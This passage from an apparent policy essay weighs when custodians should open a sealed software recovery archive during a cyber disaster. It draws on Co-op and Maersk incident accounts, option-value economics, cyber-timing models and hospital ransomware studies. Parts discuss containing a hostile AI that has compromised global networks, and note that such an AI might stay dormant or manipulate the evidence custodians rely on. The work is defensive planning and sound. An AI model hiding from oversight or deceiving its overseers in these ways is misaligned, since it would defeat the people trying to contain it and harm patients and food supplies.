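The House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) describes a more patient recovery. Rob Elsey, chief digital officer of the British retailer Co-op, told MPs that criminals had impersonated an employee on Friday 25 April 2025 and persuaded Co-op to reset the employee's account. Co-op's defences flagged the misuse within minutes. By Sunday its staff had locked accounts and cut off remote access, and the attack seemed to be under control.

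On the following Thursday, software inside the network began trying to contact a website belonging to the attackers, the usual step before ransomware arrives. Co-op blocked the addresses it recognised as hostile. But that part of the network was making about 4,000 web contacts a minute, and nobody could guarantee that the list of hostile addresses was complete, so Co-op stopped all communication there. It then found that the infection had spread to several "main controllers" (probably a transcription error for "domain controllers"). Co-op kept the block for about a week while it rebuilt roughly 40 key systems, and restored service after about 14 days.

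Co-op was therefore back in about the same time as Collins, which suggests that waiting did not slow it down much. The comparison is rough because Co-op had stopped the ransomware before it ran and had long since divided its network into separate zones, while Collins was repairing damaged machines at airports in several countries. Elsey was also describing his own company's decisions to a parliamentary committee, so he had good reason to present them favourably.

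The four quiet days between Sunday and Thursday may be the most useful detail for custodians, because anyone who took them as proof that the attackers had gone would have started restoring systems into a network that was still infected.

### Maersk's one surviving domain controller

In 2017 the shipping company Maersk lost most of its Windows computers to NotPetya, malware that looked like ransomware but spread by itself very quickly and left infected machines unable to start. The usual view is that Russia built it to attack Ukraine and Maersk was collateral damage. Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025) reports a talk by Adam Banks, who ran Maersk's information security at the time of the attack. Banks ordered the whole network shut down, which took six to eight hours. When a support team checked the Copenhagen office, eight of its 3,492 computers still worked.

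Maersk had backups of almost all its individual servers, between three and seven days old, but none of its domain controllers. Bekker's *Inside a Domain Controller Nightmare* quotes Andy Greenberg's account in Wired, which puts the number of controllers at about 150. They constantly copied their data to one another, so any one could stand in for the rest. This protected the company against the failure of a few machines, but NotPetya wiped every connected controller at once. In this common-cause loss, 150 copies gave no more protection than one because the same malware could reach them all. Banks added that the index to the backups had also been on an infected server.

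One of Maersk's domain controllers survived because a power cut had taken it offline before the malware struck. Greenberg places it in Ghana, while Banks places it in Lagos, Nigeria, and says the power had been out for 48 hours. Banks also says the local IT administrator carefully removed the hard drive, and Maersk's corporate jet collected them both. Unless someone had duplicated the drive first, an accident on the way could have destroyed the company's last copy of its directory.

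Maersk used the directory on that drive as the starting point for a new network. Microsoft could break NotPetya's encryption, but only one device at a time, so staff installed a fresh build on each machine instead of trying to clean the infected ones. They had planned to send the build out on USB sticks, but the shops did not have enough of them. Instead, Microsoft, IBM and Deloitte sent it over their own networks to their local offices, where people copied it onto sticks.

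Shepherd, in *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*, reports the chairman's account that the company rebuilt 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days, a job that would normally take six months. Banks said the business took three months to get fully back online. Both accounts can be true if the ten days cover only the main installation.

Accounts also differ on how much the drive mattered. Greenberg quotes a staff member who thought at the time that Maersk could recover nothing without the domain controllers. Banks later estimated that the drive had saved as much as four weeks. If Banks is right, Maersk could have built a new directory without the surviving copy, though it would have taken longer.

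### Why Maersk's gamble paid off

Maersk took what may have been its only copy of the directory out of a safe place, flew it to the recovery team and used it to rebuild a network that malware had just wrecked. Within weeks of the attack, the company had gone through nearly every degree of opening a recovery archive. The recovery worked, probably mainly because no one was trying to stop it. NotPetya spread automatically and could destroy a machine it reached, but it could not detect that a drive had left West Africa or change its methods when Maersk began to rebuild. A human attacker inside Maersk's network could have read the recovery team's messages and waited for the new domain controller to appear.

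Banks wanted to know early on what kind of attacker this was. Soon after the shutdown, a few security analysts went to a nearby café to find out whether someone had targeted Maersk deliberately. This seemed possible because the company burns enormous amounts of fuel, its largest customer was the US military and its biggest competitor was the Chinese government. It turned out that nobody had targeted Maersk specifically.

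The absence of an adapting attacker is only part of the explanation, though. If the surviving controller had been online on the day of the attack, NotPetya would have wiped it along with the others, without any human action. Maersk had shut down its network before it used the drive. It could also recognise infected computers easily because they no longer started. Custodians worried about hidden firmware or compiler tampering would have no such sign.

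Co-op's recovery supports the same conclusion. The human attackers had a second stage ready, but the rebuilt systems were not compromised again because Co-op had cut the attackers off first. Even an unsophisticated attacker can spoil a restoration. In posts that Muncaster also quotes, Beaumont called the ransomware at Collins "incredibly basic" and said that even a free antivirus program could detect it.

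An attacker who adapts makes opening a recovery archive early more dangerous, mostly because it is harder to be sure that containment has worked. Maersk could contain NotPetya by switching off a network it owned, and even that took most of a working day. A hostile AI might be running on networks that belong to thousands of owners.

### Choosing a backup by its evidence

Maersk's backups were only a few days old, which was good enough because NotPetya did its damage so quickly. An intruder who has been inside a network for months may have tampered with both last week's backup and last month's. For this reason *From Backup Restoration to Minimum Viable Factory Recovery*, the 2026 review of ransomware in manufacturing, advises responders to consider how clean a restore point is and how strong the evidence for that is, as well as how recent it is. They should compare the backup's age with the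 period when the attacker was present, check for exposed credentials and malware that could persist, and confirm that the restored data will still be compatible with the systems around it.

The review turns this advice into a rule for restarting part of a factory. Let M be a limited job, such as making one product on one line, and let D(M) be everything that the job depends on, including people and suppliers. The job may restart only if every item d in D(M) passes four tests:

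A(d) ≥ a, T(d) ≥ t, E(d) ≥ e, and S(d) = approved

A is the item's availability, T is how far responders trust it to be clean, E is the strength of the evidence for that trust, and S is its safety status. The lower-case letters are minimum levels that responders set. Every item has to pass every test, so a login server that runs perfectly but nobody can trust blocks the restart. Responders who can't meet the rule for the whole factory can choose a smaller job with fewer dependencies.

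The review gives an invented example in which a factory's newest backup is suspect and the attacker may have the factory's login credentials. It recommends against the fastest plan, which is to restore that backup and keep using the existing logins. Instead, it recommends restoring an older backup that responders have verified, issuing new credentials to a few operators, and running a 48-hour trial with a single product family. The example illustrates the reasoning but doesn't show that the slower plan would work better in practice.

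The rule suggests that different parts of a recovery archive should have different ages. A ten-year-old compiler may still be usable, but a staff directory of that age, though clean, would be almost useless because most of the people in it would have left. The drive from West Africa was so valuable to Maersk because it was untouched and nearly up to date.

### How often restorations fail

Attackers target backups, and can do so early. In the intrusion that The DFIR Report describes, they were on the backup server by the third day. Airbus Protect (2026), a security company, investigated a case in which an intruder used a valid account to get in through a company's remote-access system and was harvesting passwords within minutes. The intruder then downloaded tools that included an exploit for Veeam, a widely used backup program.

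Two cases cannot show how common this is, and the manufacturing review does not try to estimate it. Its author collected 1,987 different academic records, kept 342 as core evidence and added 28 official, company and incident sources. But the review counts sources that discuss a problem, not incidents in which it occurred. The author left reinfection during recovery out of the main list of failures, judging it plausible but poorly documented in public manufacturing cases.

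To calculate a useful reinfection rate, researchers would need a defined sample of attacks that includes uneventful recoveries. They would also have to separate attackers who never left from those who broke in again months later, since a new break-in is weak evidence that the victim restored too soon. Even a reliable figure for attacks on backups would overstate the danger to a sealed archive, because it would be based mostly on backup servers that attackers could reach over a network.

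The incidents that become public are not a fair sample either. A failed relaunch at Heathrow is international news, but far fewer people will have heard about Fort Scott, Kansas, where ransomware shut down City Hall and the core network. *Fort Scott restores systems after ransomware attack* (Topping, 2026) reports that the city had its systems back by 23 August 2026. If most recoveries are like Fort Scott's, the famous cases make restoration look riskier than it is. But victims also have good reasons to keep their failures quiet. Without a leaked memo and Beaumont's posts, the public might never have heard that Collins had to start again.

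These victims also had far more outside help than custodians could count on in a worldwide compromise. Deloitte and IBM supplied Maersk with 10,000 extra people, and their networks were healthy enough to carry its software. Co-op could call in forensic specialists already under contract. The attackers were criminals or automatic malware, and most of the world's computers were outside their control. None of the victims had only one source of clean software left, so their experience cannot show how often a spoiled restoration would be permanent.

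## When waiting is worth more than opening now

Suppose custodians have only one copy of the archive and think the attacker may still be active. They can open it today, or keep it shut for a month and then decide again. The archive is safer shut than open (P is greater than S), but that alone can't justify waiting, because it will be just as true next month. Waiting is worthwhile only if opening the archive later would be better than opening it today by enough to make up for the lost time.

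### Leaving a forest standing

In the 1970s, economists studied a similar problem when they asked how governments should decide whether to build on wild land. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) covers projects whose environmental costs are uncertain. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) uses the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. A government that leaves an old forest standing can still clear it later, but it can't undo the clearing.

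OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of a guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a planner who leaves a forest alone for now and will later either preserve it or clear it for farming. Preserving it is worth 320 in total if the forest turns out to be valuable, perhaps because it contains useful genetic material, but only 60 if it turns out to be ordinary. Clearing it is worth 140 in either case.

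If the two outcomes are equally likely, a planner who must commit today to the later choice should choose preservation, which is worth 190 on average. If the planner can first learn whether the forest is valuable, they will preserve a valuable forest and clear an ordinary one, which is worth 230 on average. The difference of 40 is the option value, the gain from keeping the choice open until more is known.

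Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes this in general form. Let θ stand for whatever the planner does not yet know, B(0, θ) for the later benefit of preserving the land and B(1, θ) for the later benefit of developing it. With E meaning the average over the possible values of θ:

option value = E[max{B(0, θ), B(1, θ)}] − max{E[B(0, θ)], E[B(1, θ)]}

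In the first term, the planner learns θ and then picks the better option. In the second, the planner picks the option that is better on average and cannot change it later. The first term can never be smaller, because a planner who learns θ can ignore it. Henry concluded that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are not averse to risk.

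Opening the archive, like clearing a forest, can't be undone. Custodians who wait can still keep the archive shut if investigators discover that the AI controls the hospital networks, but the discovery comes too late if they have already connected the archive to those networks.

Waiting also has drawbacks, so a positive option value does not by itself justify it. Under the rule in Bernanke's (1980) *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, a company should make an irreversible investment only when the cost of delay is greater than the expected value of the information it would gain by waiting.

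### What has to happen in the meantime

In Fisher's account, the option to postpone has value only because the decision-maker learns something by waiting. The OECD chapter likewise concludes that delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved. This condition is slightly too strict for an archive, because the situation can also improve during the wait without anyone learning more. For instance, engineers might shut down the data centres where the AI runs and make a later opening safer, even if nobody can measure by how much.

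Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, separates the value of learning during a delay from the value of being able to act later even if nobody has learned anything. Traeger shows that acting now is better only if its net benefit, compared with never acting, is greater than these two values combined. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* reaches much the same conclusion informally, arguing that delay can be better than acting now only if people expect to be better informed later or expect the action to do more good then.

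Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, assume that a planner can learn about the land without developing it. But they point out that if the only way to learn is to develop some of it, it may be right to develop a little early, even though this is irreversible and may turn out to be a mistake. Custodians are partly in that position. They can't find out whether an old disk is still readable, or whether the software on it runs, without opening the archive to the second or third degree. But their biggest uncertainty is usually whether the attacker is still active, and they can investigate that with the archive shut.

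The theory also gives firmer support to a decision about whether to open the archive at all than to one about how many hospitals should receive copies. According to *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002), the two 1974 papers established that the prospect of learning favours delay when the choice is all or nothing, or when benefits rise linearly with the amount of development. Economists have since disagreed about whether the result extends to other choices of degree. Some found that it often fails, while Narain and colleagues argue that it holds widely and that real exceptions are unusual.

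### Saving the archive for a worse emergency

Long before a hostile AI appears, a bad ransomware outbreak might tempt custodians to open the archive, although a much worse emergency could come later. The closest existing analysis is about attackers. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) models the choice of when to use a cyber exploit, a means of taking advantage of a flaw in a target's computers. Using the exploit may reveal the flaw, and the target will then fix it. If the attacker waits too long, someone may find and fix the flaw anyway. The model applies to recovery archives only by analogy, but custodians face a very similar dilemma.

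In each period, the holder sees how much is at stake and decides whether to use the resource. The holder does not know what future stakes will be, only how likely each level is. The best policy is to set a threshold, T, and use the resource whenever the stake is at least that high. The model needs five more quantities:

- p(T), the chance that a period's stake reaches the threshold
- G(T), the average gain from using the resource when it does
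- P, the chance that an unused resource survives to the next period, which Axelrod and Iliev call persistence
- S, the chance that a used one survives, which they call stealth
- w, the discount factor, or what a gain one period from now is worth today (0.95 means that it loses 5 percent)

Let V be the value of holding the resource. If the stake reaches the threshold, the holder gains G(T) on average and keeps a resource worth wSV. If it does not, the holder gains nothing and keeps a resource worth wPV. Weighting the two cases by their chances gives

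V = p(T)[G(T) + wSV] + [1 − p(T)]wPV

and collecting the terms in V on one side gives

V = p(T)G(T) / [(1 − wP) + p(T)w(P − S)]

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with a die roll that sets each period's stake from 1 to 6. The table uses the same stakes for two single-use resources (S = 0), both with w = 0.95. It compares a resource that has a 98% chance of lasting another period if unused (P = 0.98) with one that has a 50% chance (P = 0.5).

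| Threshold T | Chance p(T) | Average gain G(T) | V if P = 0.98 | V if P = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.5 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| 2 | 5/6 | 4 | 3.95 | **3.62** |
| 3 | 2/3 | 4.5 | 4.35 | 3.56 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 5 | 4.68 | 3.28 |
| 5 | 1/3 | 5.5 | **4.83** | 2.68 |
| 6 | 1/6 | 6 | 4.46 | 1.66 |

Using a single-use resource gives up the value of keeping it (wPV), so it makes sense to use it only when the stake is higher than that. For the durable resource, wPV is about 4.5, so the holder should wait for a 5 or a 6. The perishable resource will probably be gone before a 6 comes up, which lowers its wPV to about 1.7, so the holder should use it on anything except a 1.

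Whereas a higher P raises the best threshold, a higher S lowers it, because someone who expects to keep the resource after using it has less reason to save it. In Axelrod and Iliev's own figures, which use w = 0.9 and P = 0.8, the best threshold falls from 3 to 1 as S rises from 0.1 to 0.8.

The threshold also rises if the worst emergencies are far worse than ordinary ones. Axelrod and Iliev suggest replacing the stakes with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, in which case the holder of the durable resource should wait for the 32, which takes six periods on average. Custodians probably face stakes like these, since ransomware is common and a worldwide compromise would be extremely rare and extremely bad. If their archive is single-use and keeps well, they should leave it shut during a ransomware outbreak.

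Under the model, custodians have much less reason to wait after a worldwide compromise, because the stakes would be about as high next month as they are today. Axelrod and Iliev note that if the stakes are constant, the best policy is to use the resource as soon as possible, and this holds even with P = 0.98 and S = 0. But in the model, using the resource always brings the gain, whereas an archive opened within the attacker's reach might do nobody any good. Any case for waiting during the disaster therefore depends on that risk and on the chance of reducing it.

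### China's rare-earth cutoff

Axelrod and Iliev give China's 2010 halt in exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for electronics and cars, as an example of premature use. China controlled 97 percent of the world's exports, and Japan bought half of them. On 7 September a Chinese trawler collided with a Japanese patrol ship near disputed islands, and Japan detained the captain. China abruptly stopped the exports on 21 September, and Japan released the captain within three days. China resumed exports to most countries after a month and to Japan after two.

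In the model's terms, China's hold over the market had high persistence, because other countries were willing to close their own mines and buy the cheaper Chinese supply. It had low stealth, because a cutoff was bound to alert them. Axelrod and Iliev report that Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere, and that China could no longer apply the same pressure. They conclude that China should have saved the cutoff for a more important dispute than the one over a trawler captain.

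Something clearly stopped the shipments, though sources disagree about whether China imposed a ban. ChinaTalk's *Critical Mineral Export Restrictions* describes a Japanese government survey from that September, in which all 31 responding firms that traded in rare earths had run into obstacles to exports. But Reuters' *China denies rare earth ban on Japan* (2010) carries a Chinese trade official's denial, and East Asia Forum's *Did China really ban rare earth metals exports to Japan?* (2013) questions the usual account.

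More recent events are a bigger problem for the example. The Straits Times' *Xi pressures Takaichi by throttling key China mineral exports to Japan* (2026) reports that China began restricting critical mineral exports to Japan again in late 2025, after the Japanese prime minister's remarks about Taiwan. Japanese government figures cited in Global Times' *Japan's H1 dysprosium raw mineral imports plunge 82%* (2026) show that imports of dysprosium, which is used in the magnets in electric car motors, fell 82 percent in the first half of 2026 from a year earlier, and imports of yttrium fell 74 percent. Global Times is Chinese state media and has an interest in making China look hard to replace, but Sugiyama and Suzuki (2026), in *Corporate Japan's rare-earth warnings get louder as China keeps the spigot closed*, also found in Japanese company filings that the shortage was starting to affect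 the wider economy. The controls were still in force in October, according to Global Times' *Export controls on Japan aim to prevent 'remilitarization,' nuclear ambitions* (2026).

China used this power in 2010 and still had it 15 years later, though it may have been weaker for some of that time. The new restrictions do not measure S directly, because S in the model is the chance of surviving just one period. But they suggest that Axelrod and Iliev overestimated what China gave up in 2010, which weakens their case that China should have waited.

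Custodians could make the same mistake. If they assume that one opening will destroy an archive that has an even chance of surviving, they will save it for too long. In the example with the die and the durable resource, raising S from 0 to 0.5 lowers the best threshold from 5 to 4.

### Stakes that change and openings that do harm

Paulson and Griffin, in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, call the model an excellent start but think its stakes are too vague to measure. They point out that every situation looks high-stakes in a heated political atmosphere. They also think it wrong to treat each period's stakes as independent, because tomorrow's depend on today's. Finally, they object that the model leaves out the harm that can follow when the target discovers an attack, so it may encourage people to use cyber weapons "early and often".

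The objection about time is the most serious for an archive. Axelrod and Iliev accept that over very short intervals future stakes would be better modelled as depending on present ones, and custodians in a disaster would be deciding from week to week. The charge that the model encourages early use seems less fair. The model favours patience when P is high and S is low, and Axelrod and Iliev say that the gain from using a resource should take account of any losses.

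Paulson and Griffin's alternative drops the stakes. It uses a gain that changes over time, G(t), and adds a loss, L(t), which is a negative number that applies once the weapon has stopped working. The value of using the weapon at time τ is

V(τ) = P^τ w^τ G(τ) + Σ w^t {E[G(t)] S^(t−τ) + E[L(t)] (1 − S^(t−τ))}

with the sum running over every period after τ. The first part is the immediate gain, reduced by the chance that the weapon doesn't last until τ and by the discount for time. The second part adds later gains for as long as the weapon still works, and losses after that.

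They prove that if gains and losses stay constant or shrink at a steady rate, the weapon's owner should use it immediately or never. This agrees with what Axelrod and Iliev found for constant stakes, although the two models are quite different.

Waiting can be the better choice in their second version, in which the gain rises or falls at random. They applied it to the rare-earth cutoff, with P = 0.8, S = 0.1 and an 80 percent chance that the gain would rise in each period. The last available moment was the best in about half of their simulations, so they agree that China acted too soon. But that result is largely due to their assumption that the gain would probably keep rising. They also picked the best moment in each simulation after seeing how it turned out, which no real decision-maker could do.

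### One archive and one month

A model of opening an archive during a disaster needs to include the risk that the opening itself fails. The version below is very simple, and all its numbers are illustrative.

Custodians have one copy of the archive. The environment they open it in is either clean or hostile. Clean means that the attacker can't reach, alter or learn from what the custodians take out. The chance that the environment is clean is q₀ today and q₁ next month. Opening the archive in a clean environment succeeds, and a success today is worth 1. Each month of delay takes away a fraction d of that value, because people go without working systems. Opening the archive in a hostile environment achieves nothing and destroys the archive. As before, P is the chance that the sealed archive lasts the month.

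Opening now is therefore worth q₀ on average. If custodians wait a month and then open, the archive has to survive, the environment has to be clean, and the success is worth a little less. Custodians should wait if

P × q₁ × (1 − d) > q₀

Suppose the chance of a clean environment is 0.6 today and will be 0.9 next month, the archive has a 99 percent chance of lasting until then, and a month's delay reduces its value by 10 percent. Waiting is worth 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.80, while opening now is worth 0.60, so custodians should wait. With the other numbers unchanged, opening now would be better only if the delay reduced the value by more than about 33 percent.

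S does not appear in this formula because an opened archive's chance of surviving is no longer fixed. The archive survives if the environment is clean, so that chance is q. Axelrod and Iliev's holder cannot change S and can only wait for higher stakes. Custodians may be able to raise q by removing the attacker, which gives them a reason to wait even though the stakes stay the same.

### When opening now is better

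The result depends on all the inputs, and changing any of them far enough reverses it.

| Change from the example | Value of waiting | Value of opening now |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| The environment gets no cleaner (q₁ = 0.6) | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| The archive decays quickly (P = 0.7) | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Delay is very costly (d = 0.4) | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Custodians are already fairly confident (q₀ = 0.85) | 0.80 | 0.85 |

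The second row is probably the most important in practice. If nobody is making progress against the AI, waiting another month only lets the archive decay and delays recovery. In this example, waiting is worthwhile only if q rises from 0.60 to more than 0.67. If the AI is spreading faster than people can contain it, q will fall, and today may be the custodians' best chance.

The risk of losing the archive while waiting makes opening it now the better choice only if it has less than about a 74 percent chance of lasting the month. Film or disks in a dry vault should do far better than that. An archive might not if the attacker has discovered its location, and opening it quickly could then be the only way to use it.

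The example also looks safer than it is, because several small errors can combine. Suppose that q rises only to 0.75, the archive has a 95 percent chance of lasting the month, and delay reduces the value of recovery by 15 percent. Any one of these changes alone would leave waiting clearly ahead. Together they reduce its value to 0.61, which is hardly better than opening now.

Custodians will have trouble estimating any of these quantities. Axelrod and Iliev had some data on exploits, such as a finding that only 3 to 5 percent of flaws in two web browsers were independently rediscovered within three years. There is no comparable record for recovery archives, and a hostile AI might manipulate the evidence on which custodians base q and d. The formula is most useful for showing which disagreements matter. In the original example, two custodians who disagree about whether d is 5 or 15 percent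 should both wait. If they disagree about whether q will rise at all, they need to settle that before deciding whether to wait.

### What a month of investigation is worth

In the example, q rises from 0.6 to 0.9 because people spend the month removing the attacker. Investigation alone would not raise q on average. Suppose custodians think there is a 60 percent chance that the environment is clean, and they will learn the answer from a perfect test in a month. The test has a 60 percent chance of raising q to 1 and a 40 percent chance of lowering it to 0, so the average is still 0.6.

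The test is valuable because custodians can keep the archive shut if the result is bad. Let W be what an intact archive would be worth to them next month if they knew that the environment was still hostile, on the same scale as before. If the environment does not change during the month, waiting for the test is worth

P × [q₀(1 − d) + (1 − q₀)W]

With the numbers from the example, this is 0.99 × (0.54 + 0.4W), which is greater than 0.60 if W is more than about 0.17. Custodians who open the archive now have the same 60 percent chance of success and get the benefit a month sooner. By waiting, they give up that month to save the archive in the other 40 percent of cases.

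Whether W is that high depends on how long it would take to remove the attacking AI after a bad test result. Suppose removal were certain to succeed after a given number of months, with the archive decaying and the value of recovery shrinking at the same rates as before. W would then be above 0.17 if removal took less than about 14 months. So waiting for the test makes sense if custodians expect to remove the AI within a little over a year of a bad result. If they think they could never remove it, W is zero and they should open the archive now.

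A real test would be worth less than this because it would sometimes miss a dormant copy. It would be worth nothing if custodians were going to open the archive next month regardless of the result.

### How sure custodians need to be

Custodians who have waited one month can wait another, so they need a rule for when to stop. At best, another month would make them certain that the environment is clean. Even then, the archive might not have survived the month and a success would be worth less, so in the model waiting is worth at most P × (1 − d). Once q reaches that level, custodians should open the archive, because nothing they could learn or do in another month would make up for the delay.

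With P = 0.99 and d = 0.10, the limit is about 0.89. In the original example, custodians should therefore wait one month, until q is 0.9, and then open the archive despite a one-in-ten chance of losing it. If the loss from delay were only 1 percent a month, the limit would be 0.98, and they could require much stronger evidence before opening it. Below the limit, whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how fast q is rising.

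Paulson and Griffin's point about losses applies here too. A failed opening might do harm beyond the loss of the archive, for example by giving the attacker private signing keys. If that harm were as large as the benefit of a success today, the limit in the example would rise from 0.89 to about 0.95. A second, independent copy would lower the limit, because a failed opening would no longer be final.

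## What delay costs

The one-month example assumed that delay reduces the good an archive can do by 10 percent. Opening at once would be better only if that loss exceeded about 33 percent. Nobody has measured whether the loss would be that large in a real disaster. But researchers have studied what happens to patients when hospitals lose their computers, and have modelled what would happen to food supplies if the world lost its infrastructure. Their results make up most of the case for opening early.

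### Patients in hospitals without computers

Ransomware gives researchers something close to an experiment, because it takes away a hospital's computers suddenly and, as far as anyone can tell, at a time unrelated to how ill the patients are. In *Hacked to Pieces?*, Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay linked attacks on US hospitals to records from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. An earlier draft, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay's *Hacked to Pieces?*, reports 74 attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021.

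The researchers compared patients who were already in hospital when an attack began with patients who had left during the previous five weeks. People still in hospital on a given day tend to be sicker than those who have gone home, so that comparison alone would mislead. The researchers therefore made the same comparison at hospitals that were not under attack, and took the difference between the results as the effect of the ransomware. They did this with two control groups.

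| Control group | Admissions | Average in-hospital death rate | Added by the attack | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar hospitals elsewhere in the same state | 278,301 | 3.74% | 1.27 points | 34% |
| Hospitals attacked at least five weeks later | 1,438,350 | 3.64% | 1.40 points | 38% |

For every 1,000 patients in hospital when an attack began, about 13 or 14 more died there than would have otherwise. Given the statistical uncertainty, the true number could be as low as 4 or as high as 23. Leaving out the two largest attacks lowers the estimates only slightly.

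The draft found no matching rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge. So some of the extra deaths may have been among people who would otherwise have died soon after going home. If so, the attacks shortened those lives by less than one would assume from the headline figure.

*Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports the study's estimate that 69 to 76 Medicare patients died over the whole period, or about one a month. The review itself covers 59 studies from 13 countries, and much of the harm in it is lasting injury, not death. In Ireland in 2021, an attack interrupted radiotherapy for cancer patients partway through their courses, which gives tumours time to regrow. In another study, the share of hip-fracture patients who developed pressure ulcers rose from 2.1 to 3.1 percent after an attack.

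Patients who need treatment within minutes seem to do worst. Pham, Loo and colleagues (2024), in *Ransomware Cyberattack Associated With Cardiac Arrest Incidence and Outcomes*, studied two hospitals next to a healthcare organisation hit by ransomware. Among people whose hearts stopped outside hospital, the share who survived with good brain function fell from 40 percent in the four weeks before the attack to 4.5 percent in the four weeks after it began. Two hospitals see few such patients in a month, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

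Short outages may do much less harm. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) examined the 2017 ransomware outbreak that infected 34 English hospital trusts. Admissions at those trusts fell by about 6 percent and they cancelled some 13,500 outpatient appointments, but the study found no rise in deaths in emergency departments. On the day the malware struck, a researcher found a way to stop it spreading. Emergency departments across England recorded only 310 deaths that week, too few to reveal a small effect, and the count excluded deaths on the wards. *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* found that hospitals affected by WannaCry had a higher standardised mortality index in 2017, but this is only a correlation, and hospitals with outdated computers may also have had other problems.

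All of these patients had a working hospital nearby, which patients in a worldwide compromise would lack. In the McGlave draft, neighbouring hospitals took in nearly all the emergency patients that the attacked ones lost, and death rates at the neighbours did not rise. If every hospital in a region lost its computers, ambulances would have nowhere to take patients, so the ransomware figures are probably too low for that situation.

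However, hospitals adapt. According to the published abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), the number of patients treated fell by 17 to 24 percent in the first week and recovered within three weeks. Some of that recovery came from restored computers and some, presumably, from staff getting used to paper. If staff adaptation accounts for much of the recovery, an outage does the most harm per day in its first weeks, and custodians who have already waited a month have less to gain from hurrying.

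### Food, power and the price of containment

A long outage could kill far more people through hunger than through bad hospital care. In *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) modelled trade in wheat, maize, soybeans and rice, which supply about 60 percent of the world's calories. One of their scenarios is a worldwide loss of infrastructure, which they say globally coordinated cyberattacks could cause. The electricity grid fails, and factories stop making fuel, fertiliser and pesticides. They took estimates of how far each country's harvests would then fall and cut its exports by the same proportion. In the model, most countries lost between a quarter and a half of their imports of these crops.

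Those figures describe the years after farmers have used up their stocks of fuel and fertiliser. The harvest would be better in the first year, while some stocks remained. The model leaves out prices, new trading partners and the other effects of industrial collapse. It also leaves out export bans, which seem likely if governments expect their own people to go hungry.

A worldwide power failure is close to the worst case, since a hostile AI that has broken into the world's software would not necessarily cause one. But people might cut the power themselves. Gruetzemacher's most severe class of containment measures shuts down power and production on purpose. He expects this to disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people, and would reserve it for when human disempowerment looks imminent. He says even cutting off digital networks for days could cause an unprecedented supply-chain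 catastrophe.

Custodians who wait for neutralization also have to count the damage from containment, because the containment measures stay in place while they wait. Gruetzemacher points out that this damage grows, perhaps significantly, if neutralization takes a long time. In the model, a cautious response to the AI can therefore raise d, the monthly cost of delay, well above what the AI's attack alone would produce.

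People could avoid this by giving up on neutralization and choosing Gruetzemacher's extreme option of permanent containment or wholesale replacement. For example, they might restore power but keep every network and consumer device disconnected, though he expects that the AI would then keep quiet and people would be strongly tempted to reconnect. Containment and replacement would both be enormously expensive, but neither requires proof that the last dormant copy is gone.

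Although replacing the machines looks extremely cautious, it would probably mean opening the archive sooner, because the new machines would need its software. Custodians would be waiting for new equipment out of the AI's reach instead of for the AI's removal, and engineers can schedule only the equipment.

### How a sealed archive ages

The example also assumed that a sealed archive has a 99 percent chance of lasting another month. At that rate, it has an 89 percent chance of lasting a year but only a 30 percent chance of lasting ten years. Custodians can ignore the risk of decay when deciding whether to wait a month, but it is a strong argument against waiting indefinitely.

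Some storage media last longer than others. GitHub chose film for its Arctic vault because film should last for centuries. Flash drives hold data as electric charge that slowly leaks away, and the moving parts of a hard drive can seize after years without use. The archive's spare machines also age, since batteries leak and some electronic components dry out, so the equipment that reads a disk may fail long before the disk does. In 1986 the BBC published a survey of British life on laser discs to mark 900 years since the Domesday Book. Within about 16 years, working players were so rare that specialists had to rescue the contents, while the original book was still readable.

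Knowledge can disappear faster than equipment. In the 2000s the United States needed more Fogbank, a classified material, to refurbish nuclear warheads. It had last made Fogbank in the 1980s, had kept few records of how, and had lost almost all the staff who knew the process. Relearning it took years and cost tens of millions of dollars. An archive's printed instructions should prevent the worst of this, but instructions rarely include everything an experienced person knows. In a disaster the loss could also be sudden, because an archive may depend on a handful of custodians who could fall ill, flee or die.

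Archived software becomes less compatible with new computers as it ages. An operating system needs a driver, a small program, for each kind of hardware it controls, and it cannot include drivers for hardware that had not been designed when it was archived. A system sealed ten years before the attack would run on the archive's own spare machines but might not start on the computers in most hospitals. Most of this incompatibility develops before the attack, while manufacturers are still releasing new models, so waiting a few more months once the attack has begun would add little to the problem.

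### Flaws found in the meantime

An archived program also gets easier to attack as people find more of its flaws, and AI has sped up the search. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reports that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own in almost everything it examined. Working with one researcher, the same model effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a proposed method for signing files that experts had been reviewing for two years. This took 60 hours and about $100,000. HAWK was not yet in use, so the attack put no working system at risk, but it gives some idea of how quickly a capable model can find such weaknesses.

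Defenders use the same tools to repair systems, but a sealed archive gets none of those repairs. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) quotes an industry letter which says AI is already helping to fix weaknesses that have "accumulated for years".

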